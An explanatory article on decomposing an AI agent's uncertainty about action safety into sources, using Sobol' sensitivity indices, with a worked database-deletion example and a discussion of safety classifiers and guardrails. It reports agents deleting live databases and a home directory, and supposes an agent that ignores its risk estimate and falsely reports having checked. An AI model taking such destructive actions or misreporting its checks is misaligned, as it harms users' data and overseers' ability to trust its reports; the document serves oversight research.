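# Tracing an AI System's Uncertainty About Whether an Action Is Safe to Its Sources

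## Why one number for "probably safe" is not enough

An AI agent is a language model with added components that let it observe and change things outside itself. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, a language model can tell someone how to book a flight, while an agent can go through the airline's website, fill in the forms and complete the purchase. Agents also write code, run commands and manage databases, and some of those actions are irreversible. A person or another program has to judge beforehand whether such an action is safe.

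An agent is uncertain whether an action is safe when its evidence fits several situations and the action would do harm in some of them but not in others. Some systems state this uncertainty as a probability. In others, it shows only when someone asks the same question several times and gets different answers. The uncertainty usually has more than one source, such as a missing fact, a misread screen, an unclear request, or no settled view of how bad the loss would be. Tracing it means working out how much comes from each source, so that an overseer (a person or program able to hold the action back) can decide what to check first. Most of the mathematics comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each of a model's inputs contributes to the uncertainty in its output.

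In July 2026 a developer lost a website's database to a mistaken judgment of this sort. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 directly to the database and let it run commands unsupervised. The agent ran a command in Prisma, a database tool, that empties a scratch database before working in it. It gave Prisma the address of the live database as the scratch one, and the command reset all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. Most of the data could be recovered from backups and from data that survived elsewhere, and the site was only a personal project. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that when an agent deleted the live database of a company, PocketOS, in April, three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds. The harm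 from deleting a live database therefore depends on things such as whether a copy survives and whose data it was, and an agent can be unsure of any of them.

### Kinds of source

A source here is one judgment whose uncertainty contributes to uncertainty about whether an action is safe. Factual sources concern the state of the world. For example, an agent about to delete a folder may not know whether a backup exists. Perceptual sources concern what the agent has in front of it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. The two kinds overlap, since whether a folder is temporary is also a fact, but it helps to call a source perceptual when the agent already has the evidence and the doubt is about whether it has read that evidence correctly.

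The meaning of the request can be uncertain too. "Clear out the old customer records" could mean archiving them or permanently deleting them, and inspecting the records won't show which. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes proposals to treat underspecification, where the user has left something out, separately from gaps in the model's knowledge.

The last source of uncertainty is value, meaning how much a given harm should count. Two engineers can agree that a command will erase a week of test results but disagree on whether that is a nuisance or a disaster. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent, gives an example of a scale that settles such judgments by decision. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source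 code 10. Another company could reasonably give the deleted rows a 4. Anthropic used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which keeps the seriousness of the harm distinct from the meaning of the request.

Other classifications cut the field differently. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, list five sources and pair each with a response:

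- ambiguity in the task, which calls for a clarifying question;
- missing knowledge, for which the agent should look something up or defer;
- unreliable tools, whose results it should verify or request again;
- errors carried over from earlier steps, which call for replanning or rollback;
- claims taken over from other agents, which need weighing against dissenting views.

The list does not include value. That is understandable in a survey concerned mainly with whether agents complete their tasks, but a safety check has to give the harm some weight, and that weight may be the source of the uncertainty.

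### What a single probability leaves out

Several proposed safety checks base their decision on one number. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that checks a system's proposed output before it takes effect. The guardrail estimates the probability that a candidate action will cause specific harms, and withholds the output if the estimated odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a set margin. (The design can also return the intermediate statements behind an estimate, so the overseer can see more than the number.) *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sketched an earlier version that also raises a warning if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. This lets doubt about meaning and value trigger a warning separately from the probability estimate.

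One number may be enough to decide whether to block or allow an action. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) acknowledges that the source of an agent's uncertainty might be irrelevant when the agent has to decide immediately. But the source can matter to an overseer who has time to investigate before deciding. Suppose three agents each report a 25% probability that deleting a database will do harm.

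- One is sure that no backup exists and gives one chance in four that the database is live. Reading the server's address would settle the matter, and a search for backups would be wasted effort.
- Another is sure that the database is live and gives one chance in four that the backup is unusable. Somebody should try restoring it.
- The last knows that the database is live and has no backup, and gives one chance in four that the user meant a different one. The remedy is to ask.

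Better calibration would not help here. A system is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives an event probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of them. All three agents could meet that standard. So could a system that gives a 25% chance of harm for every deletion in a company where one deletion in four does harm. As Lin and colleagues point out, a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still carry no information about which cases are dangerous.

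Replacing the one number with several is not enough either, because combining them correctly requires knowing how the events they describe are related. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that takes two steps, each with a perfectly calibrated success estimate of one half. Multiplying the estimates gives a quarter for the whole task. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true probability is one half, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero.

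The reasons for doubt are also easily lost before they reach the overseer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that one component of an agent usually passes the next a finished command, which looks the same whether the choice behind it was clear or nearly a tie. Attaching a confidence score can mark the command as risky, but the score often doesn't show why it is risky or which remedy fits.

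The strongest practical evidence for undivided verdicts comes from Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each command and either lets it run or blocks it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. On these figures, a yes-or-no classifier is much better at stopping dangerous commands than a tired person clicking through prompts.

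The testers had the same bare choice, to approve or refuse a command with no pointer to what might be wrong with it, so their results don't show that people are useless as overseers. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may refuse more often when they have something to examine, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

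The classifier's weaknesses also have different sources. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the announcement of the original release, warned that risky actions might get through if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the system lacked context about its environment. These problems need different fixes. To supply missing context, Anthropic later gave the classifier the current state of the code repository before any command that could discard unsaved work, but this doesn't help when a request is ambiguous. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

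The number may also be wrong. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested a range of uncertainty signals on agents and found that several transferred unreliably and that, for some, higher confidence was associated with failure. The scores came from completed runs, so the results don't show whether acting on the scores during a run would prevent any harm.

### Uncertainty that a check can reduce

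Checking is worthwhile only where it can reduce the uncertainty. Uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce is usually called epistemic, and uncertainty due to randomness, which more knowledge could not reduce, is called aleatoric. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Greek for knowledge and the Latin for dice. The standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, used in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is the toss of a fair coin, where no further information or training would give a language model more than a 50% chance of predicting the result. For epistemic uncertainty, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* uses the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili also has a 50% chance of being right, but could find the answer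 in a dictionary.

Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on who is asking and what means they have. A person who knew the exact physical state of the coin could beat 50%. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on engineering risk, calls uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (another spelling of aleatoric) if not. This definition suits an overseer well, although researchers dispute whether the split is adequate for agents that can ask their users questions. Uncertainty about whether last night's backup works is epistemic, since someone can try it, while uncertainty about whether a disk will fail during tonight's backup is aleatoric for nearly everyone. Uncertainty about a database's value fits the split poorly, because inspecting the database will not reveal how much its loss ought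 to matter. Its owner can still decide that, and to that extent the uncertainty is reducible.

### The database example

We can put numbers on this with an invented example in which an agent is about to delete a database. The request is clear, but three judgments remain open.

| Symbol | Judgment | Kind of source | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Is the database on screen the live one? | Perception | 1 if live, 0 if a test copy |
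| F | Is a usable backup missing? | Fact | 1 if none exists, 0 if one does |
| V | How serious would the loss be? | Value | 1 or 3 |

The agent assigns the action a harm score, Y = P × F × V. Multiplication is appropriate because the score should be 0 if the database is a test copy or a backup exists, no matter how valuable the data is.

Each source has two equally likely values, and the sources are independent. These assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. In practice, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to have the live database or a test copy open should not run a delete command. The sources would also not be independent, because companies are more likely to back up live databases than test copies.

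Of the eight equally likely combinations, six give a score of 0, one gives 1 and one gives 3, so the mean is (1 + 3)/8 = 0.5. The probability of no harm is 75%, which a one-number check would report as "probably safe".

The variance measures how widely the score spreads around its mean. It is the average squared distance of the possible scores from the mean. Scores of 0 and 1 both lie 0.5 away, which squares to 0.25. A score of 3 lies 2.5 away, which squares to 6.25. The average is (7 × 0.25 + 6.25)/8 = 1. More than three quarters of that comes from the worst combination, which is a live database, no backup, and a serious loss. If the agent had known all three answers, the variance would have been 0.

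A conditional expectation is the mean after learning one thing while the rest stays unknown. If the database is live, the mean score rises from 0.5 to 1; if it is a test copy, the mean drops to 0. The mean also rises to 1 if there is no backup and drops to 0 if there is one. Learning how serious the loss would be moves the mean less, to 0.75 if V is 3 and to 0.25 if V is 1. Variance indices express these shifts as shares of the total variance.

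### Three questions about a source

An overseer might want to know how much of the uncertainty comes from a given source, how resolving that uncertainty would change the decision, or whether the system's action depends on the source at all. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ for the same source.

V, the seriousness of the loss, contributes some of the uncertainty because learning it changes the mean score. Suppose the agent may delete only if the mean score is below 0.2. The mean is currently 0.5, so the agent must hold back. Learning V would bring the mean to 0.25 or 0.75, and neither would change the decision, but learning that the database is a test copy would allow the deletion. If the limit were 0.3, V would matter too, because a V of 1 would be enough to allow the deletion. The variance of the score is the same under both rules, but V's information value,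 the expected improvement in the decision from learning a source first, is different. Lin and colleagues make a related point about agents in general, that how likely a run is to fail matters less than whether stepping in now would change the outcome.

Both calculations assume that the agent acts on the harm score, but it may not. An agent might delete whatever database the user's message names, ignoring the screen, and afterwards write that it had checked. An analysis of P would then describe a calculation that does not affect what the agent does. To find out whether this is happening, someone has to change the evidence, for instance by replacing the live label on the screen with a test label, and run the agent again from the same point. An agent's own account is weak evidence. In the Prisma case that Antipov reports, the agent promptly admitted fault, but the admission came after the deletion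 and does not establish why it used that address.

Dividing up uncertainty also differs from explaining why a model gave its answer. An explanation starts from the answer and looks for what produced it. Suppose the agent has established beyond doubt that the database is live. The mean harm score is now 1, twice what it was, and a good explanation of the high score would put the live database first. But P no longer carries any uncertainty, so an overseer who checked it again would learn nothing. Only the backup and the seriousness of the loss are left to check. The two tasks are most alike when the question is whether an action depends on a source, because answering it also means finding what produced the behavior.

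## Deleting a database: dividing the variance among independent sources

In the database example, the harm score is Y = P × F × V, where P indicates whether the database is live, F indicates whether a backup is missing, and V measures how serious the loss would be. Y has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides that variance among the three sources and their combinations.

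The resulting shares are called Sobol' indices, after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol', who published them in Russian in 1990 and in English in 1993. He built on a decomposition that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli added the total index in 1996. Researchers use the indices in many fields, including safety-critical ones, and especially to analyze physical phenomena, according to *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021). The calculation below assumes that the sources are independent. Correlated sources need other tools, such as Shapley effects.

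### Main effects and interactions

To divide the variance by hand, write each source as its mean plus a deviation. P has a mean of 0.5, so P = 0.5 + p, where p is +0.5 for a live database and −0.5 for a test copy. In the same way, F = 0.5 + q, where q is +0.5 if there is no backup and −0.5 if there is one. V has a mean of 2, so V = 2 + v, where v is +1 or −1. Multiplying the three together gives

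Y = 0.5 + p + q + v/4 + 2pq + pv/2 + qv/2 + pqv

The 0.5 is the mean score. The terms p, q and v/4 are the main effects. Each measures how much one source moves the mean score while the others stay unknown. For example, a live database adds 0.5.

The remaining terms are interactions, which correct the error left by adding the main effects. If the database is live and has no backup, the main effects alone predict a score of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The true mean is 2, and the term 2pq adds the missing 0.5. If the database is a test copy with a backup, the main effects predict −0.5, which is impossible, and the same term raises the prediction to 0.

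Hoeffding's decomposition divides the variance of any function of independent inputs, whether or not the function is a product, as long as that variance is finite. The main effect of a source is the mean of Y given that source, minus the overall mean. The interaction of two sources is the mean of Y given both, minus the overall mean and the two main effects. Larger groups follow the same pattern. Each term averages to zero over any one of its sources, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of Y.

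| Part of the score | Term | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | p | 0.25 |
| F alone | q | 0.25 |
| V alone | v/4 | 0.0625 |
| P with F | 2pq | 0.25 |
| P with V | pv/2 | 0.0625 |
| F with V | qv/2 | 0.0625 |
| P, F and V together | pqv | 0.0625 |
| Total | | 1 |

Since the total is 1, each variance is also a share. With a different total, one would divide by it.

### First-order and total indices

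With three sources there are seven shares, and with d sources there are 2^d − 1. Most analyses therefore report only two numbers for each source X_i:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

T_i = E[Var(Y | all sources except X_i)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index, S_i, measures only the main effect of source i. We calculate S_P from the mean score for each value of P, which is 1 for a live database and 0 for a test copy. Those two means have a variance of 0.25, so S_P is 0.25.

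T_i is the total index. To find it for P, we fix the other two sources, compute the variance that remains in the score, and average over the four equally likely cases. With no backup, the score is 0 or 3 when V is 3, a variance of 2.25, and 0 or 1 when V is 1, a variance of 0.25. With a backup, the score is always 0, so the variance is 0 for both values of V. The average is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.625. Adding up the four rows of the table that involve P gives the same result.

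| Source | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| P: is the database live? | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| F: is a backup missing? | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| V: how serious is the loss? | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 0.5625 | 1.5 |

An overseer needs both the first-order index and the total index. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) applies the same mathematics to the choices analysts make when processing data. It describes the first-order index as the variance that settling one choice eliminates, and the total index as the variance that remains when everything else is fixed.

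If there is time for only one check, the best choice by first-order index is P or F. Checking either removes a quarter of the variance on average, while checking V removes about 6%. If the database turns out to be a test copy, the variance falls to 0. But if it turns out to be live, serious harm becomes more likely and the variance rises from 1 to 1.5, so even a worthwhile check can leave the overseer less certain than before.

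If the overseer has time for two checks, the first-order indices are a poor guide to which two to choose. Learning both P and F removes 75% of the variance, because it removes the variance due to their interaction as well as their main effects. Once the overseer knows P, checking F removes a further 50 percentage points on average, twice as much as checking F alone. Learning P and V would remove only 37.5%.

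The total index is the one to use when deciding which sources to ignore, because a source is safe to ignore only if its total index is close to zero. V has a first-order index of just 0.06, but a quarter of the variance remains when everything except V is known. All of that remaining variance comes from one situation, a live database with no backup, where the score could be 1 or 3 depending on V.

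The first-order indices sum to about 0.56 because they leave out the interactions, which account for the other 0.44. The total indices sum to 1.5 because they count each interaction once for every source involved in it, so they can't be read as shares of the uncertainty. An overseer who read them that way would attribute 125% of the uncertainty to P and F together.

In extreme cases a source can have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. For example, suppose an agent is about to run an update script on a database, and each is equally likely to be the old or the new version. The script does damage if the versions differ. Learning only one of the versions leaves the chance of damage at one half, but learning both removes the uncertainty. Someone who ranked checks by first-order index would therefore conclude that neither was worth making.

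### Why harm produces large interactions

Serious accidents usually happen only when several things go wrong together. A leaked password, for example, does damage only if it still works and somebody finds it. Each safeguard that holds multiplies the harm by a number close to zero, which is why the harm score is a product.

The even odds in the example make the interactions smaller than they would usually be. When each failure is less likely, each source alone explains less of the variance, and more of it depends on the failures coinciding. Suppose the agent instead assigns a one-in-ten chance that the database is live and a one-in-ten chance that the backup is missing, and leaves V unchanged. The first-order indices of P and F fall to about 0.07 each and that of V to 0.002, so interactions make up about 85% of the variance. The total indices of P and F rise to about 0.91 each.

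Starting from the expected situation and changing one thing at a time, the most natural way to test a safety judgment, is unreliable here. The expected situation is a test copy with a working backup, which scores 0. Making the database live leaves the score at 0 because the backup exists, and removing only the backup leaves it at 0 because the database is a test copy. Raising V alone doesn't change the score either, so the tester would conclude that none of the three matters. Starting instead from a live database with no backup and a V of 3, the tester would conclude that all three matter a great deal. Sobol' indices don't depend on the starting point in this way because they average over all the combinations, weighted by how likely each one is.

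The shares of variance depend on those weights. With the one-in-ten odds, only 1% of the scenarios can cause any harm, and they produce nearly all the variance, so a small error in the estimated chance of a missing backup changes the variance considerably.

### Estimating the indices by sampling

Nobody can work through every combination when the sources take many values. The standard remedy is to sample, in these steps:

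1. Decide how likely each value of each source is.
2. Draw N scenarios at random and write them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column per source. Draw another N independently and write them as a matrix B.
3. For each source, copy A and replace that source's column with the one from B. With d sources, this makes d further matrices.
4. Compute the harm score for every row of every matrix.
5. For a source's total index, compare each score from A with the score from the same row of the copy with that source's column replaced. Average the squared differences and divide by twice the variance of Y.
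6. For its first-order index, subtract each score from A from the corresponding score in that copy and multiply the difference by the corresponding score from B. Average the products and divide by the variance of Y.

Step 5 works because the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is, on average, twice the variance. The two rows differ in only one source, so comparing them isolates the variance that remains when the other sources are fixed. For example, a row of A might have a live database, no backup and a V of 3, which gives a score of 3. If the matching row of B has a test copy, replacing P lowers the score to 0, and the squared difference is 9. Step 6 works because the row from B and the altered row share only one source, so any tendency for their scores to be high together must come from that source.

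The procedure takes N(d + 2) evaluations, with N each for A, B and the d altered copies. *A galactic tug-of-war* (2025) used it on a galaxy formation model with 11 inputs. The N required depends on the function. *Interpretable machine learning of halo gas density profiles* (2025), which had six inputs, set N to 16,384 and checked that the indices had converged. Ten sources would require 12,000 evaluations at N = 1,000 and 196,608 at N = 16,384.

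The Alan Turing Institute warns that the technique becomes increasingly difficult and computationally demanding beyond 10 to 20 inputs. With d inputs, the number of evaluations needed for first-order and total indices grows only in proportion to d + 2, though the sample size N may have to grow as well. The steep increase in computation comes from estimating every interaction separately, since ten inputs have 1,023 indices.

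Sampling may not be necessary for an agent's safety judgment. Ten yes-or-no sources have 1,024 combinations, so scoring every one takes less computation than drawing 1,000 rows for each matrix, and there is no sampling error. An overseer can also change the probabilities later and recompute the indices without scoring anything again. Sampling becomes the better choice when sources have more values, since ten sources with three values each have 59,049 combinations.

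Rare harm is another reason to list the combinations where possible instead of sampling them. If an action does damage only when three independent conditions hold, each with one chance in ten, a sample of 1,000 scenarios will contain one harmful case on average. The estimated indices would then depend on that single case, and they could not be estimated at all if the sample contained none.

### Using a language model as the function

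The function Y can be a language model that reads a scenario and returns a harm score, so the procedure doesn't need a formula. For the database, an experimenter would write eight prompts, one for each combination of premises. Each prompt would specify whether the database is live, whether a usable backup exists and how seriously to count the loss, then ask for a score on a fixed scale. The probabilities of the premises come from a separate source, such as the agent's own estimates or the company's records.

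The results can expose a fault in the model's judgment. The harm must be zero if the backup works, whatever else is true. A model that adds a few points for each worrying premise would give a substantial harm score to deleting a backed-up test copy. Its first-order indices would sum to nearly 1, with hardly any interaction, where the correct figure is 0.56.

Some evidence from a very different task suggests that language models' answers contain few interactions. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested how 14 models answered for personas with combined attributes, such as a transgender person who is also a senior citizen. In the 13 open models, its method found interactions in an average of 22 of 738 combinations on the main scores, or 3%. A simpler baseline that relied on single attributes flagged 52 per model under a comparable test, and the two methods agreed on only about nine. Whether models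 treat safeguards in this mostly additive way is unknown, but the result shows that crude tests can both report false interactions and miss real ones.

Changing a premise is also different from deleting it. If the prompt leaves out the line about the backup, the model has to guess, and the score reflects the guess. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) found a similar difference inside two small language models. It either replaced one component's output with the output from another prompt or set it to zero, and measured both changes with the formula in step 5. When GPT-2 small had to recall facts, replacing the output of one early component gave an index 2.3 times as high as zeroing it. The replacement index ranked that component first of 24, while conventional importance scores ranked it between 9th and 13th. The paper also treats an estimate above 1 as a warning that the intervention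 has pushed the model outside its normal range, since a true total index cannot exceed 1.

### Separating the noise between runs

A language model may give the same prompt different scores on different runs. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and setting it to zero doesn't fully prevent this variation. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to how providers run their models, including how they compress the models, group requests and spread the load over machines.

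The law of total variance separates this noise from the variation that the premises cause:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | premises]) + E[Var(Y | premises)]

The last term is the noise. You can estimate it by asking for the score several times with the same premises, computing the variance of the answers, and averaging that variance over the scenarios.

Noise especially distorts the total index. Suppose the model always answers 0 where 0 is right, but in the two harmful scenarios its answers are one point too high or one point too low, equally often. The noise variance is then 1 in two of the eight scenarios, or 0.25 on average, which raises the variance of single answers from 1 to 1.25. Applying step 5 to single answers would give V a total index of 0.4 instead of the correct 0.25. An irrelevant premise, such as the color of the database's icon, would get 0.2, because two runs can differ even when nothing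 relevant has changed. The first-order index of P would fall from 0.25 to 0.2.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) averages K runs of a random simulation of infection at each point before computing the indices. With ten runs per scenario in the database example, the noise variance falls to 0.025 and the index of the irrelevant premise to about 0.02. The experimenter can then subtract the estimated noise to remove most of what is left. This takes ten times as many calls, which is 80 for the eight scenarios but 120,000 for ten sources sampled with an N of 1,000.

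It is hard to estimate from published figures how much noise to expect. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributed only about 1% of the variance in language models' results on reasoning tasks to repeating the run. But it fitted that effect to whole benchmarks, after accounting for the individual questions. Randomness that affects one answer but not the next would therefore mostly be counted in the unexplained variance, which was about a quarter of the total.

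Repeating the question also reduces only some kinds of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random components, which shrink with averaging over more runs, wordings or test items, from design choices such as the model, the temperature and the scoring method. Running one model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how that model tends to answer, but another model may answer differently.

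### Wording and other unwanted influences

The wording of the prompt is another input that should not matter. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured its effect by altering exam-style questions without changing the right answer. They added typos, extra spaces, strings of quotation marks or irrelevant personas, or had a model paraphrase the question. A language-model judge checked 2,400 of the riskier alterations and found five that removed something needed for the answer.

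Their full formula applies the law of total variance twice. With Q for the question, W for the wording and Y for whether the answer is correct, it reads

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Q]) + E[Var(E[Y | Q, W] | Q)] + E[Var(Y | Q, W)]

The three terms are differences in difficulty between questions, differences between wordings of the same question, and noise between runs of the same wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so they could not estimate the noise, and their figure for wording includes it. They therefore treat that figure as an upper bound.

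That figure was roughly half of the variance for most of the six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two commercial models since replaced by newer ones. It is a total index, as defined above, so it includes any effect that a wording has on all questions alike, as well as cases where a typo affects the answer to one question but not another.

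Typos and other damage to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points, while paraphrasing lowered it by at most 0.4. An experimenter who tested a harm scorer only with neat paraphrases could therefore conclude too early that it was stable. On one benchmark, pairs of alterations lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by up to about 45%, far more than any single alteration did, and the result depended on which alteration came first. These results come from exam questions and don't show how wording affects judgments of harm.

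*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses a task closer to a safety judgment. Five small models rated how harmful 2,000 social media comments were, either one at a time or in batches of 25. Assigning the same comments to new random batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions, while renaming the labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 6.5%. In four larger models, 8% to 15% of harm decisions changed between batches.

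Xie and Alanwar then used Hoeffding's and Sobol's decomposition to find which features of the batch caused the variation. They redrew some features and kept others fixed, which is the principle behind swapping columns. Across two tasks, rating harm and grading short answers, the order of the other items accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation between batches, and the item's own position for 9% to 32%. Which other items were present accounted for 15% on average. A true variance share cannot be negative, so the slightly negative estimates for some interactions reflect sampling error.

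They also measured the noise by running the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel, which changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions. Repeating the same prompt would therefore not average out most of the instability. Even majority votes over nine different orders left more than half of the changed decisions in place. The database experiment should put each of the eight scenarios in its own prompt.

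A source that contributes little of the variance in a score can still change a noticeable number of the yes-or-no decisions based on that score. In Xie and Alanwar's model, a decision flips when the underlying score crosses a threshold, and the number of flips grows with the square root of the variance that a source contributes. With the threshold at the median, a source with 1% of the variance flips 4.5% of decisions, and one with 10% flips 14.4%.

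### Sobol' indices of a language model's decisions

Researchers had applied the indices to other kinds of AI before using them on language models' decisions. *Look at the Variance!* computed them for regions of an image to find which ones a classifier relied on, and *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) used total indices to rank the concepts behind a text classifier's output. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that when people used methods of this kind to understand image models, the methods helped reveal biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. So even a correct division of the variance may be of little use to the person who has to act on it.

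Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) apply this method most directly to a language model's decisions in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They gave four models 1,000 profiles of loan applicants and asked whether each was a good or bad credit risk. They scored each decision using the probabilities the model assigned to the words "Good" and "Bad", which avoids the noise of sampling an answer. (This is harder with a model that reasons at length first, since the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it happens to produce.) They were mainly interested in gender bias, and computed first-order indices to check that altering a model's internal representation of gender had not disturbed its use of other information. The largest indices changed by at most 0.01.

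The indices also show what the models relied on when the profiles mentioned neither gender nor a name:

| Model | Credit history | Employment duration | Checking account | Sum of the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.05 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.15 |

The same three variables had the most influence in all four models, but Fin-Llama3, which had extra training on financial text, depended on credit history far more than the others did. Cyberey and colleagues report no total indices, so the table cannot show whether, for example, a poor credit history matters more when the applicant has also just started a job.

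In the last column, the five largest first-order indices alone sum to more than 1 for three of the four models, which could not happen if the inputs were independent and the estimates exact. Sampling error may contribute, since 1,000 profiles cover only a small part of the combinations that 20 variables allow. Cyberey and colleagues also note weak to moderate correlations between job and employment duration and between age and housing, so the same variation in the model's answers can count toward two variables.

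## The same database with correlated sources

The sources in the database example may be correlated, like the loan applicants' details. Suppose the agent hasn't looked at the server or tested a backup, and takes both answers from one old inventory page, which lists the database as live and without a backup. Both entries are probably right if the page is current, and probably wrong if the company has since started using the server for something else. The agent still gives P and F a 50% probability each, but they are no longer independent.

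Suppose P and F agree 80% of the time. Then the probability is 0.4 for a live database with no backup, 0.4 for a test copy with a backup, and 0.1 for each of the two mixed cases. V is still independent of both and equally likely to be 1 or 3.

Harm is possible only if the database is live and has no backup, so the correlation raises the chance of harm from 25% to 40%. It also raises the mean score from 0.5 to 0.8 and the variance from 1 to 1.36. An agent that judged P and F each correctly but treated them as independent would underestimate all three figures.

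### What happens to the first-order and total indices

The definitions still apply, so we compute the indices as before. If the database is live, a backup is missing with probability 0.8, and the mean score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it is a test copy, the score is 0. The variance of these two means is 0.64, so P has a first-order index of 0.64/1.36 = 0.47. F has the same index. The means for V are 0.4 and 1.2, which gives an index of 0.12. The three indices sum to 1.06.

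The total index of P is computed from the variance that remains in the score when F and V are fixed. With a backup, the score is always 0, so its variance is 0. Without one, the database is live with probability 0.8, and the variance is 0.16 when V is 1 and 1.44 when V is 3. The average variance over the four combinations of F and V is 0.4, so the total index of P is 0.4/1.36 = 0.29. F and V each have the same total index as P, so the three sum to 0.88.

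*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) gives the usual rule that, with independent sources, first-order indices sum to at most 1 and total indices sum to at least 1. The correlated example violates both bounds. The total index of P is also below its first-order index, which cannot happen with independent sources. Learning P now also reveals a good deal about F, which raises P's first-order index. Someone who already knows F can make a fair guess at P, so learning P then removes less uncertainty, which lowers its total index.

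| P and F agree | Chance of harm | Variance | First-order, P | Total, P | First-order, V | Total, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 50% (independent) | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 40% | 1.36 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

We would expect the first row at a company that backs up its live databases but seldom backs up test copies. Harm is rare there, and learning P alone explains little.

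In the last row, P and F are exact copies. Each has a total index of 0, because anyone who knows one knows the other. If the sources were independent, the overseer could safely ignore both, but here the overseer can ignore only one of them.

The indices still measure what they are defined to measure. An overseer with time for one check should still choose P or F, since checking either removes 47% of the variance on average. But the first-order index no longer measures what a source contributes by itself, and the difference between the two indices no longer measures interaction.

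The sampling procedure for independent sources fails here because it replaces the column for P with values drawn without regard to F, so the altered rows contain far too many live databases with backups. It would estimate the total index of P at 0.46 instead of 0.29. The experimenter has to redraw P in each row from its conditional distribution given that row's F and V. Sometimes the other inputs allow only one value, so redrawing changes nothing. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives the example of two inputs that can each be 0 or 1 but are never both 1, so when the first is 1, the second has to be 0.

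### Why the variance has no single split

As before, p and q are the deviations of P and F from their means. Learning P moves the mean score by 1.6p, of which p comes from P itself and 0.6p from its correlation with F. Learning F moves the mean score by 1.6q, which also includes a part due to the correlation. Both first-order indices therefore count the shared part.

In *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) draw the shared part as the overlap of two circles. They point out that in linear regression, one common measure of importance counts the overlap twice and another leaves it out.

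One could instead count the overlap once, for whichever source is checked first. Checking P first removes 47% of the variance, and then checking F removes a further 24%. If the order is reversed, F removes 47% and P removes 24%. Both accounts are accurate, and one can't choose between them from the numbers alone.

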